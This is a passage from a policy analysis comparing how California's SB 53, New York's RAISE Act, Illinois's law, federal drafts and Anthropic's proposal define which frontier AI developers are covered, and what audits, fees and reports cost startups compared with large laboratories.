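The revenue test matters most for laboratories that rely on investors' money. Three such American laboratories each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025: Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati; and Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers. At $2 per chip-hour, $2 billion would pay for almost 18 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Private companies do not have to publish their revenue or training compute, so outsiders can only guess which of them have crossed either threshold.

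The law can treat such laboratories very differently depending on their business plans. In 2025, Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, earned little and used the model only internally, it would not have to publish anything, and the state might not know that the model existed. A developer owes the short report only when it makes a model available to others, and only large developers owe the framework and the summaries of internal risks.

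Reflection AI planned to release the weights of its frontier models. A release above the compute threshold would require the short report but no summary of dangerous capabilities, although nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If the models were free and popular, the company could have millions of users and still have far less than $500 million in revenue.

Thinking Machines' first product, released in October 2025, let customers fine-tune open models built by other companies. *More on SB 53* says that companies adapting someone else's model have no obligations under SB 53. A reader disputes this in a comment on the post, because the law counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On this reading, a startup could become a frontier developer by making a small adjustment to a model trained with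 more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU avoids this problem with its one-third rule, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

For a laboratory with $2 billion, the exemption saves little, since even the full $5 million a year is 0.25% of its capital. For a startup that has raised $150 million and spent $112 million of it on one training run, $5 million is 13% of the remaining $38 million. If neither company has revenue, California's test treats them the same. A test based on capital or yearly spending could distinguish between them.

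A laboratory that sells nothing has no customers who could misuse its model, which is an argument for regulating it lightly. But someone could still steal the model, or the laboratory could lose control of it. Large developers must address both dangers in their frameworks by covering the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

The case for extending the framework requirement to these laboratories depends mainly on whether frameworks prevent accidents. A framework that costs $0.3 million a year is worth writing if it reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.03 percentage points, which is a small reduction to expect from a company with a model near the frontier. However, a company could meet the requirement with a vague document that changes nothing, and *More on SB 53* predicts that the law will do little to reduce risk at companies of any size. If that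 is right, covering more laboratories would add costs with little or no gain in safety. If frameworks do change behaviour, the revenue test exempts some developers that could easily afford to write them.

### The objections and the supporters' reply

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in a joint letter that SB 53 exempted too many small developers and said it should "focus on model risk, not developer size". Like the working group, they pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. They overlooked the lighter tier, which lawmakers had added only days earlier.

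Established companies had a commercial reason to make this argument, because in the earlier example each incumbent earns 2.24 more when the rule covers the weaker rival. But the same groups asked for less frequent reporting, lower penalties and 60 days to correct violations. Those requests would have lowered costs for the companies already covered, so they look more like ordinary opposition to regulation than an attempt to burden rivals.

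*More on SB 53* agrees that a revenue test contradicts the purpose of the law: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it." It also objects to counting revenue from outside AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and the law gives them a reason to license a model instead of building one. The post concedes that almost all of them would license one anyway, because training a frontier model is so expensive.

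Another of its objections is that large companies could outsource the work to exempt developers. A bank could pay an independent laboratory $200 million to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and neither would become a large frontier developer if the laboratory had no other sales. The laboratory would still have the lighter duties, but neither company would have to publish a safety framework.

Other industry groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against it, but Brookings says OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law and mainly wanted federal rules to override state ones. Both accounts can be true if the money came from other companies. In *California’s AI law works by staying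 narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, praises the two thresholds as clear and narrow for now but wants a better definition of a frontier model.

Supporters replied that the law exempts startups. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised the bill for sparing smaller companies, saying that few of them would build powerful models and that they "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The first point is a good reason to exempt companies below 10^26 FLOP, but the compute threshold already does that without the revenue test. It doesn't justify lighter duties for companies above 10^26 FLOP, because they have already trained, or begun to train, a very large model. For those companies, supporters have to rely on the cost of compliance, which is a convincing argument for a startup that is short of money but a weak one for a startup with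 billions of dollars.

Exempt startups may still end up doing some of the compliance work. Brookings expects safety reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, and says some venture investors worry about the cost to their portfolio companies. *More on SB 53* advises exempt developers to plan for the exemption to shrink or disappear.

### How many companies the law covers

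Epoch AI's data contradict Brookings's claim that no existing model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Brookings also wrote that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs, and estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

| Source | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | None | Five to eight companies |
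| Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025 | "Only a few" | Include OpenAI and xAI |
| Epoch AI's list to mid-2025 | Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 | xAI and Anthropic |
| Epoch AI's estimates of May 2026, cited by CSIS | Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 | xAI and OpenAI |

Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released months before SB 53 passed, used more than four times the threshold amount of training compute. The claim about orders of magnitude is also wrong, because the threshold is only 2.6 times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024.

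The estimate of five to eight companies is harder to check. A large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so revenue alone could not bring a company into scope if no model had reached 10^26. But the law also covers a developer that has begun a training run and intends to exceed the threshold, and Google, Meta or Microsoft could have done so without outsiders knowing. Epoch's two lists together include only three developers, and even those are uncertain, since the later estimates no longer include Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's later disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that outside estimates can also be too high.

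xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are all well above $500 million in revenue once affiliates count. On the public estimates, therefore, no known developer is in the lighter tier, and the revenue test may not yet have spared anyone. A well-funded laboratory could have crossed 10^26 in secret. More will be able to afford it as computing gets cheaper.

### Revising the test

California may make the full duties more expensive before many developers become subject to them. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September after a series of incidents with AI agents, Governor Newsom asked for advice on requiring large frontier developers to host independent verifiers in their laboratories for regular audits. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. If the audits raised the cost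 of crossing the revenue threshold from $5 million to $10 million, a developer with a 20% margin would need $50 million in extra revenue to cover the full $10 million.

The recommendations that followed in November may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies" and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Read literally, this would remove both thresholds, though a bill could still limit the duties to frontier developers. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to pursue legislation quickly after taking office in January.

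SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions still open in putting the law into practice. This choice also matters outside California because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

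The legislature told the department to aim the definition of a large frontier developer at "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory that has billions from investors but no sales is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could recommend a test of capital or spending. The department must also favour simple definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can check. No single measure does well on all these criteria.

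| Measure | Can the developer know it before training? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's revenue | Yes | Mostly for listed companies |
| Planned training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Rarely |
| Money raised from investors | Yes | Partly, from announcements |
| Planned research spending | Yes, as a budget | Rarely |
| Model's test results | No | If the tests and the model are public |

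Revenue is simple and known in advance, but a revenue test misses the laboratories just described. Adding a test of money raised would catch the richest of them, which tend to announce their funding rounds. The department has to follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so if Congress chose a different test, the department would have reason to recommend the same one in its review.

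## How New York, Illinois and Congress changed California's test

New York and Illinois copied both of California's thresholds, so their laws add no near-frontier developers to the upper tier. They make that tier more expensive, though, because Illinois requires a yearly outside audit and both states charge large developers for the regulator's costs. In Congress, a June 2026 draft would entirely exempt developers with $50 million or less in revenue and require the largest developers to be audited every six months.

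### Two thresholds in three states

According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million to train, and distilled models that cost at least $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the legislature later replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

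The amendment matters most to developers with large training runs and few sales. The startup in the earlier example, which had raised $150 million and spent $112 million of it on one training run, would probably have had New York's full duties under the original test. The amended test gives it only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The table compares California's law with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

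| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
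| Who pays the regulator | Taxpayers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Protections for safety employees | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Published summaries sometimes differ from the statutes. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives New York's old $100 million cost test. CSIS lists Illinois's deadline for incident reports as 15 days when the statute allows three, so a startup that relied on the CSIS figure could file late.

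Developers below the revenue threshold have much the same duties in New York and Illinois as in California. They pay no fees and need no auditor, and the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A company that only uses another firm's model or builds an application on it is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

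Both states will publish lists of the large developers that have registered. From 2027, outsiders should be able to see which companies accept that they are above both thresholds. For now, they can only guess from estimates of training compute.

### Who pays the regulator

New York's law sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large frontier developers pay its operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs". Illinois charges them the estimated cost of administering its law, plus any shortfall from earlier years. A company that doesn't register owes $1,000 for each day of delay on top of its unpaid share.

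Each developer pays a "pro rata" (proportionate) share, but neither law specifies what the share should be proportionate to. Suppose the office costs $2 million a year, which is what California's Justice Department expects to spend on enforcement, and five large developers with combined revenue of $500 billion split the bill. Each would pay $400,000 if they split it equally, but one with $600 million in revenue would pay only $2,400 if they split it by revenue.

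Even the equal share is less than 0.07% of that developer's revenue, so the fee alone will not drive anyone out. But how the fee is split determines whether it is another fixed cost or works like the revenue levy described earlier, under which smaller companies pay much less. An equal split would also give the existing payers a small reason to want more companies above the threshold, because a sixth developer would cut each share from $400,000 to about $333,000.

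Developers below $500 million in revenue get the regulator's services free. If one of them reports an incident, large developers pay for the regulator's review. Taxpayers cover such costs in California, and would also do so under the federal draft. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

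### Illinois's yearly audit

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California and New York require little beyond transparency. Illinois also requires an outside party to check whether a company follows what it has published.

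The auditor must examine whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, model reports and summaries of internal risks. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework. The developer has to give the auditor unredacted documents but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

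The audit is narrower than an evaluation of the model. The auditor only has to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, not repeat them, which should save a good deal of specialist time and computing. But a company that promised very little can pass easily, so a developer that wants a cheap audit has an incentive to write a modest framework, although customers, journalists and other regulators can also read it.

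To keep the audit independent, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor also needs experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms can meet all these conditions while the industry is young.

Timing could also favour established companies. Suppose a developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and the audit duty starts 90 days later, in early April. Its established competitors will have had auditors for a year by then, and may have reserved the best ones. A growing company that expects to cross the threshold can start looking early, but it may have to commit to an auditor before it knows whether it needs one.

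### What a second and third law add

When definitions match, a developer can reuse most of its work across states. The three states' required frameworks cover nearly the same subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks of using a model internally. One document can satisfy all three if it meets the strictest wording. The states also accept the same system card as a model report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result "a de facto national compliance standard".

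The earlier illustration put paperwork at about $0.3 million a year. Suppose that adapting and filing the documents in another state costs a tenth of that, that regulator fees are $400,000 in each of the two states that charge them, and that an audit costs $1 million. Before any spending on evaluations or security, a large developer then pays:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Framework and reports written for California | $0.30 million |
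| Adapting and filing them in New York and Illinois | $0.06 million |
| Regulator fees in New York and Illinois | $0.80 million |
| Illinois audit | $1.00 million |
| **Total** | **$2.16 million** |

On these assumptions, the second and third laws add $1.86 million. Only $60,000 of that comes from repeating work, and almost all the rest comes from duties that California does not impose. The total is 0.36% of revenue for a developer with $600 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $20 billion.

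Where the laws differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, so New York's deadline is in practice a national one. This adds little extra cost because all three states already require a warning within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Illinois also calls for machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which a developer can produce once and use everywhere.

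The duties in New York and Illinois apply in addition to those under other laws, so penalties can add up across states. A large developer that publishes one misleading statement about catastrophic risk could owe up to $1 million each in California, New York and Illinois, or $3 million in total. A second such statement could bring penalties of up to $7 million, because New York and Illinois triple their maximums for later violations.

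Some of the remaining duplication is avoidable. New York can accept a federal incident report in place of a state one. Illinois can treat compliance with an equivalent federal law as compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would save developers filing time but would not reduce the cost of an audit.

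Matching laws add very little work for a near-frontier developer below the revenue threshold. It publishes the same short report and sends the same incident notice to more recipients. Its main risk is that the laws will diverge. For example, New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements, which the law does not limit to large developers.

### The $50 million floor

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its frontier rules borrow heavily from the states, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes an important difference in scope. Under the draft, a company above the 10^26 FLOP threshold would count as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million.

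| Yearly revenue of a developer above 10^26 FLOP | Three state laws | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | Lighter duties | None of the frontier duties |
| $50 million to $500 million | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Over $500 million | Full duties, with a yearly audit in Illinois | Full duties, with an audit every six months |

The middle tier would contain companies that sell access to a frontier model but are not yet large businesses, such as a startup that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and earns $150 million a year from subscriptions. On public estimates, no known developer fits this description yet. A developer in this tier would publish a report with each new model and report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. It would not need a published safety framework or an auditor.

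A successful startup might be subject to only the lighter duties for a short time. If its revenue doubles every year, it will grow from $50 million to $500 million in about three years and four months. At 25% growth a month, that takes just over ten months, so the startup would need to prepare for the full duties almost as soon as it had learned the lighter ones.

The revenue floor most helps laboratories that rely on investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would have no duties under the frontier rules until its revenue passed $50 million, however large its training runs became. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (preemption). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this could override all three state frontier laws. If it did, such laboratories would be free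 of even the light state duties that now apply to them.

That exemption would save very little money. If reporting incidents and keeping someone on call cost a laboratory $20,000 a year, the duty would justify its cost by reducing the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.002 percentage points. A company with no revenue but billions in the bank can easily afford that. A company with $10 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP must also have raised a lot of money, since the training run alone costs about $112 million. The exemption therefore seems unlikely to help any struggling firm.

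### Audits every six months

The draft is stricter than Illinois's law for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check compliance and judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate for catastrophic risks. Judging adequacy requires more technical expertise than Illinois's audit. The federal centre could order extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model.

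At an assumed $1 million per audit, the cost looks like this:

| Yearly revenue | One audit a year | Two audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The burden is heaviest just above the threshold. A developer with a 20% margin would need $10 million in extra revenue to pay for two audits a year. Later audits may cost less than the first because the auditor already knows the company.

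A company deciding whether to enter the market would consider the present value of a recurring cost, which is much larger than the yearly amount. At a discount rate of 10%, $2 million a year forever has a present value of $20 million. Investors would notice a cost that large, since it is 18% of the cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP.

The revenue threshold lowers the expected cost for a startup. Suppose a startup has a one-in-five chance of reaching $500 million in revenue, and would take five years to get there. Discounting the $20 million over those five years reduces it to about $12.4 million, and accounting for the chance that the startup never has to pay reduces it to about $2.5 million. An audit requirement that begins only after a company succeeds is a much weaker barrier to entry than one that begins with its first large training run.

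### Whether licences raise the price of an audit

A developer that must have an audit can either pay the auditor's price or break the law. Under the federal draft, breaking the law could cost up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a licensed auditor with few competitors could charge a great deal. Illinois's penalties put a lower ceiling on the price. A developer quoted $5 million for an audit might calculate that a first fine of $1 million was cheaper, although it would also face bad publicity.

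Licensing reduces the number of auditors, at least at first, and getting a licence costs money. Suppose each audit firm spends $1 million a year on applications, insurance and extra staff to keep its licence. If eight large developers each need two audits a year and four firms split the work evenly, each firm would do four audits, and the licence would add $250,000 to the cost of each one. With 40 developers and the same four firms, each firm would do 20 audits, and the licence would add $50,000 to each.

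A high revenue threshold spares smaller developers from audits but leaves only a few customers to cover the auditors' fixed costs. Audits cost the most for a company that has just crossed the threshold and has no established relationship with an auditor. A smaller developer could also have to pay for an expensive audit if a bank or an insurer wanted a licensed one before signing a contract.

Licensing auditors would also reduce some costs. Developers would not have to investigate each auditor's competence, and auditors could reuse methods that a single regulator had approved. One federal licence would also be cheaper than separate state licences, whose combined cost auditors would pass on to developers. California has moved towards certifying verifiers, and Virginia's legislature ordered a study of the subject in 2026 after dropping its own licensing scheme.

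Licensing auditors would probably raise prices in the first years, when few firms can qualify. Later prices would depend mostly on how many licences the regulator grants. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. That comparison is only partly reassuring for a startup, since four firms dominate the auditing of large companies.

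### The FRONTIER Act and two stricter proposals

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates a category of "very large frontier developer". Licensed auditors would assess whether these developers' frameworks, governance and safety measures were adequate.

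The bill has thresholds for computing, revenue and expenditure. The expenditure test can reach a laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue, which California's test cannot. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new official in the Commerce Department could raise all three thresholds by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower them. If the official can only raise them, regulation could release companies from the law as computing became cheaper, but Congress would have to act to bring in developers whose models reached dangerous capabilities with less computing. The European Commission can designate such models itself.

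As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *HR9925*, from the policy tracker PolicyRisk. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the revised version, a large developer would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones. Illinois's provision on equivalent federal laws could remove part of the overlap.

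Transformer reports that two stricter proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to others without being instructed to.

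For a small developer, these duties could cost far more than an audit. Waiting for approval costs a company sales, so in dollars the burden falls mainly on the largest developers. But a large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a startup with one model has nothing else to sell. If the startup spends $10 million a month, a three-month wait uses up $30 million of its investors' money, enough for 30 audits at the price assumed above. Whether an approval rule covers them therefore matters much more to near-frontier developers than whether a disclosure rule does.

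### Six companies and no threshold

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by six named companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The deadline for hiring outside auditors came later, when the White House set dates in December for putting the accord into practice, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Because the accord has no compute or revenue threshold, a startup cannot come under it by buying more computing or earning more revenue, and nobody has to measure training compute.

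This resembles the version of the earlier market example in which the rule exempts the weaker rival and every incumbent makes less profit. A wish to drive out small competitors therefore does not explain why the six companies signed. They may have wanted to improve safety, please the government or head off a stricter law.

A list of names goes out of date quickly because it omits any company that reaches the frontier after the signing, whereas a law with thresholds covers new developers automatically. Signatories can also leave a voluntary agreement when the commitments become inconvenient. The accord avoids imposing costs on smaller companies mainly by not covering their models.

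### Who would gain from a single federal rule

Supporters of federal legislation often present it as relief from conflicting state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the act, praising it for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Small firms seem to have the most to gain, since they have the fewest lawyers to compare 50 sets of rules.

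Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of PerceptIn, a startup that went out of business after its compliance costs passed $344,000 per deployment project. It also describes a hiring tool that must satisfy separate rules in California, Colorado and New York City. These burdens come from laws on how businesses use AI. The Great American AI Act draft would preempt only rules on developing models, so it would leave those laws in place and would not have reduced PerceptIn's costs.

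Replacing the three frontier laws would save exempt firms almost nothing, because complying with them costs those firms very little. A startup that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under any of the three. A startup that has trained such a model but earns less than $500 million might save the few thousand dollars it costs to send the same report to two more states.

Large developers would not necessarily save money either. Under the assumptions used above, the three state laws cost them $2.16 million a year. The federal draft would remove the fees and extra filings but require two audits, for a total of about $2.3 million. Large developers would, however, gain protection from future state laws. If ten states each required a separate $1 million audit, the audits would cost $10 million a year. This helps explain why OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism"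 in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the proposal as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law.

The current laws require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. They do not prescribe how to train a model, so they do not force developers to train separate models for different states. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation raises the possibility that contradictory state rules could do so, and no laboratory could afford 50 training runs. Even one additional run at California's threshold would cost about $112 million, more than 50 times the total yearly cost of the three state laws. That expense would ruin a near-frontier developer, but Google could absorb it.

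The better argument that federal preemption would help small firms also concerns laws that states have yet to pass. Michigan's bill would set its threshold by spending on computing instead of revenue, and it would require outside audits. A startup with no sales could be covered after one large training run. Preemption would protect it from that bill and from any other state law with a spending threshold.

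Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption of state laws would do more harm than good as written. Preemption would save near-frontier developers almost nothing now, since they have almost no compliance costs, but it would protect them for three years from state audit requirements that may never become law. The public would lose the incident reports that states now require from laboratories with $50 million or less in revenue.

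## Anthropic's proposed 10^25 line and the objection that it burdens startups

The three state laws and the June federal draft set their compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. The framework Anthropic published the same month would lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure the EU uses, but would exempt any developer without large AI revenue or a large research budget. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objects that the lower threshold would eventually reach startups. His objection is strong if compute is the only test, but much weaker if the rules also take revenue or research spending into account.

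### How "and" and "or" decide who is covered

Anthropic's rule combines three tests:

- **C:** the developer trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- **R:** it earns more than $500 million a year in AI revenue.
- **S:** it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The rule covers a developer that meets

C and (R or S)

The table uses three invented companies as examples. The last two columns show the results under the compute threshold without the money test, and under California's test for its full duties.

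| | Largest training run | AI revenue | AI research spending | Anthropic's rule | 10^25 alone | California, full duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | $80 million | $300 million | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Laboratory without sales | 5 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Software company | 4 × 10^24 | $3 billion | $700 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

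The startup passes only the compute test, the software company passes only the revenue test, and the laboratory passes the compute and spending tests. A rule that applied to anyone who passed at least one test would cover all three, while a rule that required passing every test would cover none. California would exempt the laboratory from its full duties even if the training run were ten times larger, because the laboratory sells nothing, but the spending test would bring it under the rule.

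Anthropic proposes no lighter tier, so the startup would have no obligations under the framework. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the proposal, Anthropic writes that the rules should apply "only" to developers that meet these tests. A covered developer would have to certify every year that it had followed its safety framework, publish a risk report every six months, and engage an independent evaluator. Penalties would scale with worldwide revenue, which would be easier on smaller companies than the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million.

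### Sacks's objections

Sacks had made a broader charge in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. By August 2026 he was saying that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

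Sacks objected to the threshold on 17 October 2026, the day after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his post, in which he asks whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

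Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the line was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that smaller developers would therefore have to pay to comply with rules meant for more advanced systems, while richer laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

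The ratio of 100 concerns only the compute test. Anthropic's rule exempts the startup in the table whether the compute line is at 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27, because the startup's AI revenue and research spending are both below the rule's thresholds. Moving the line affects only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, and few people would consider those developers small.

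Sacks's claim about Silicon Valley is more plausible for companies that adapt other firms' models. In July he named two startups, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, that had further trained the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's framework defines when such a company becomes the developer of the adapted model. If the compute from the original training run counts, many successful application companies could have enough revenue to be covered. Cursor said in late 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. A clause like the EU's one-third rule would remove most of this risk.

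### Whether the draft bill kept the money test

Sacks was attacking the draft bill, which may not have had the same scope as the framework. The evidence that the bill kept the money test is indirect. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". That suggests the scope carried over, but Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Cimino listed the main criticisms as preemption, the power to block models, risk thresholds and updates, and did not mention the cost to startups.

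Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a Chinese business commentary, counts only five companies that would qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. But it uses the test from the June framework, so the count does not show what the bill contained. Sacks's word "eventually" does not show this either, because a compute threshold alone would reach more companies as chips got cheaper, and a money test would reach more as startups grew.

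The bill's terminology also doesn't show whether it has a revenue test. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a passage that refers to "the frontier developer", a term that California defines without a revenue test and the June federal draft defines with one.

The draft probably kept the financial test, since dropping it would have been a large departure from a proposal Anthropic had promoted for months. If it did drop the test, Sacks's complaint would apply, because a company that had spent $11 million on one training run would have had the same duties as Google.

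### Whether the rule covers a weaker rival

In the earlier market example, incumbents gain from a fixed compliance cost only if the rule covers the weaker rival and that rival then leaves the market. Anthropic's money test exempts the rivals that would be easiest to drive out, and those it covers have enough revenue or investors' money that they are unlikely to leave.

**Compliance cost for a developer exactly at one of the money thresholds**

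| Yearly compliance cost | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of a $1 billion research budget |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 4% | 2% |
| $50 million | 10% | 5% |

A developer with $500 million in revenue and a 5% margin makes $25 million before compliance costs, so compliance would have to cost more than that to cause a loss. Security is the duty most likely to cost that much. Anthropic wants protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and mentions sophisticated state attackers. If a regulator took that to mean level 5 on RAND's scale, security could cost $100 million a year or more. A mid-sized covered company would have good reason to contest that clause, regardless of its view of the compute threshold.

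Outside evaluations might be cheap under the draft bill. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. That is bad for safety, but it would also make little sense for a company trying to raise its rivals' costs. The stricter June framework suggests licensing evaluators, assigning them at random in important cases and paying them from a common industry fund. Such a fund would favour smaller developers if contributions rose with revenue, but Anthropic does not specify whether they would.

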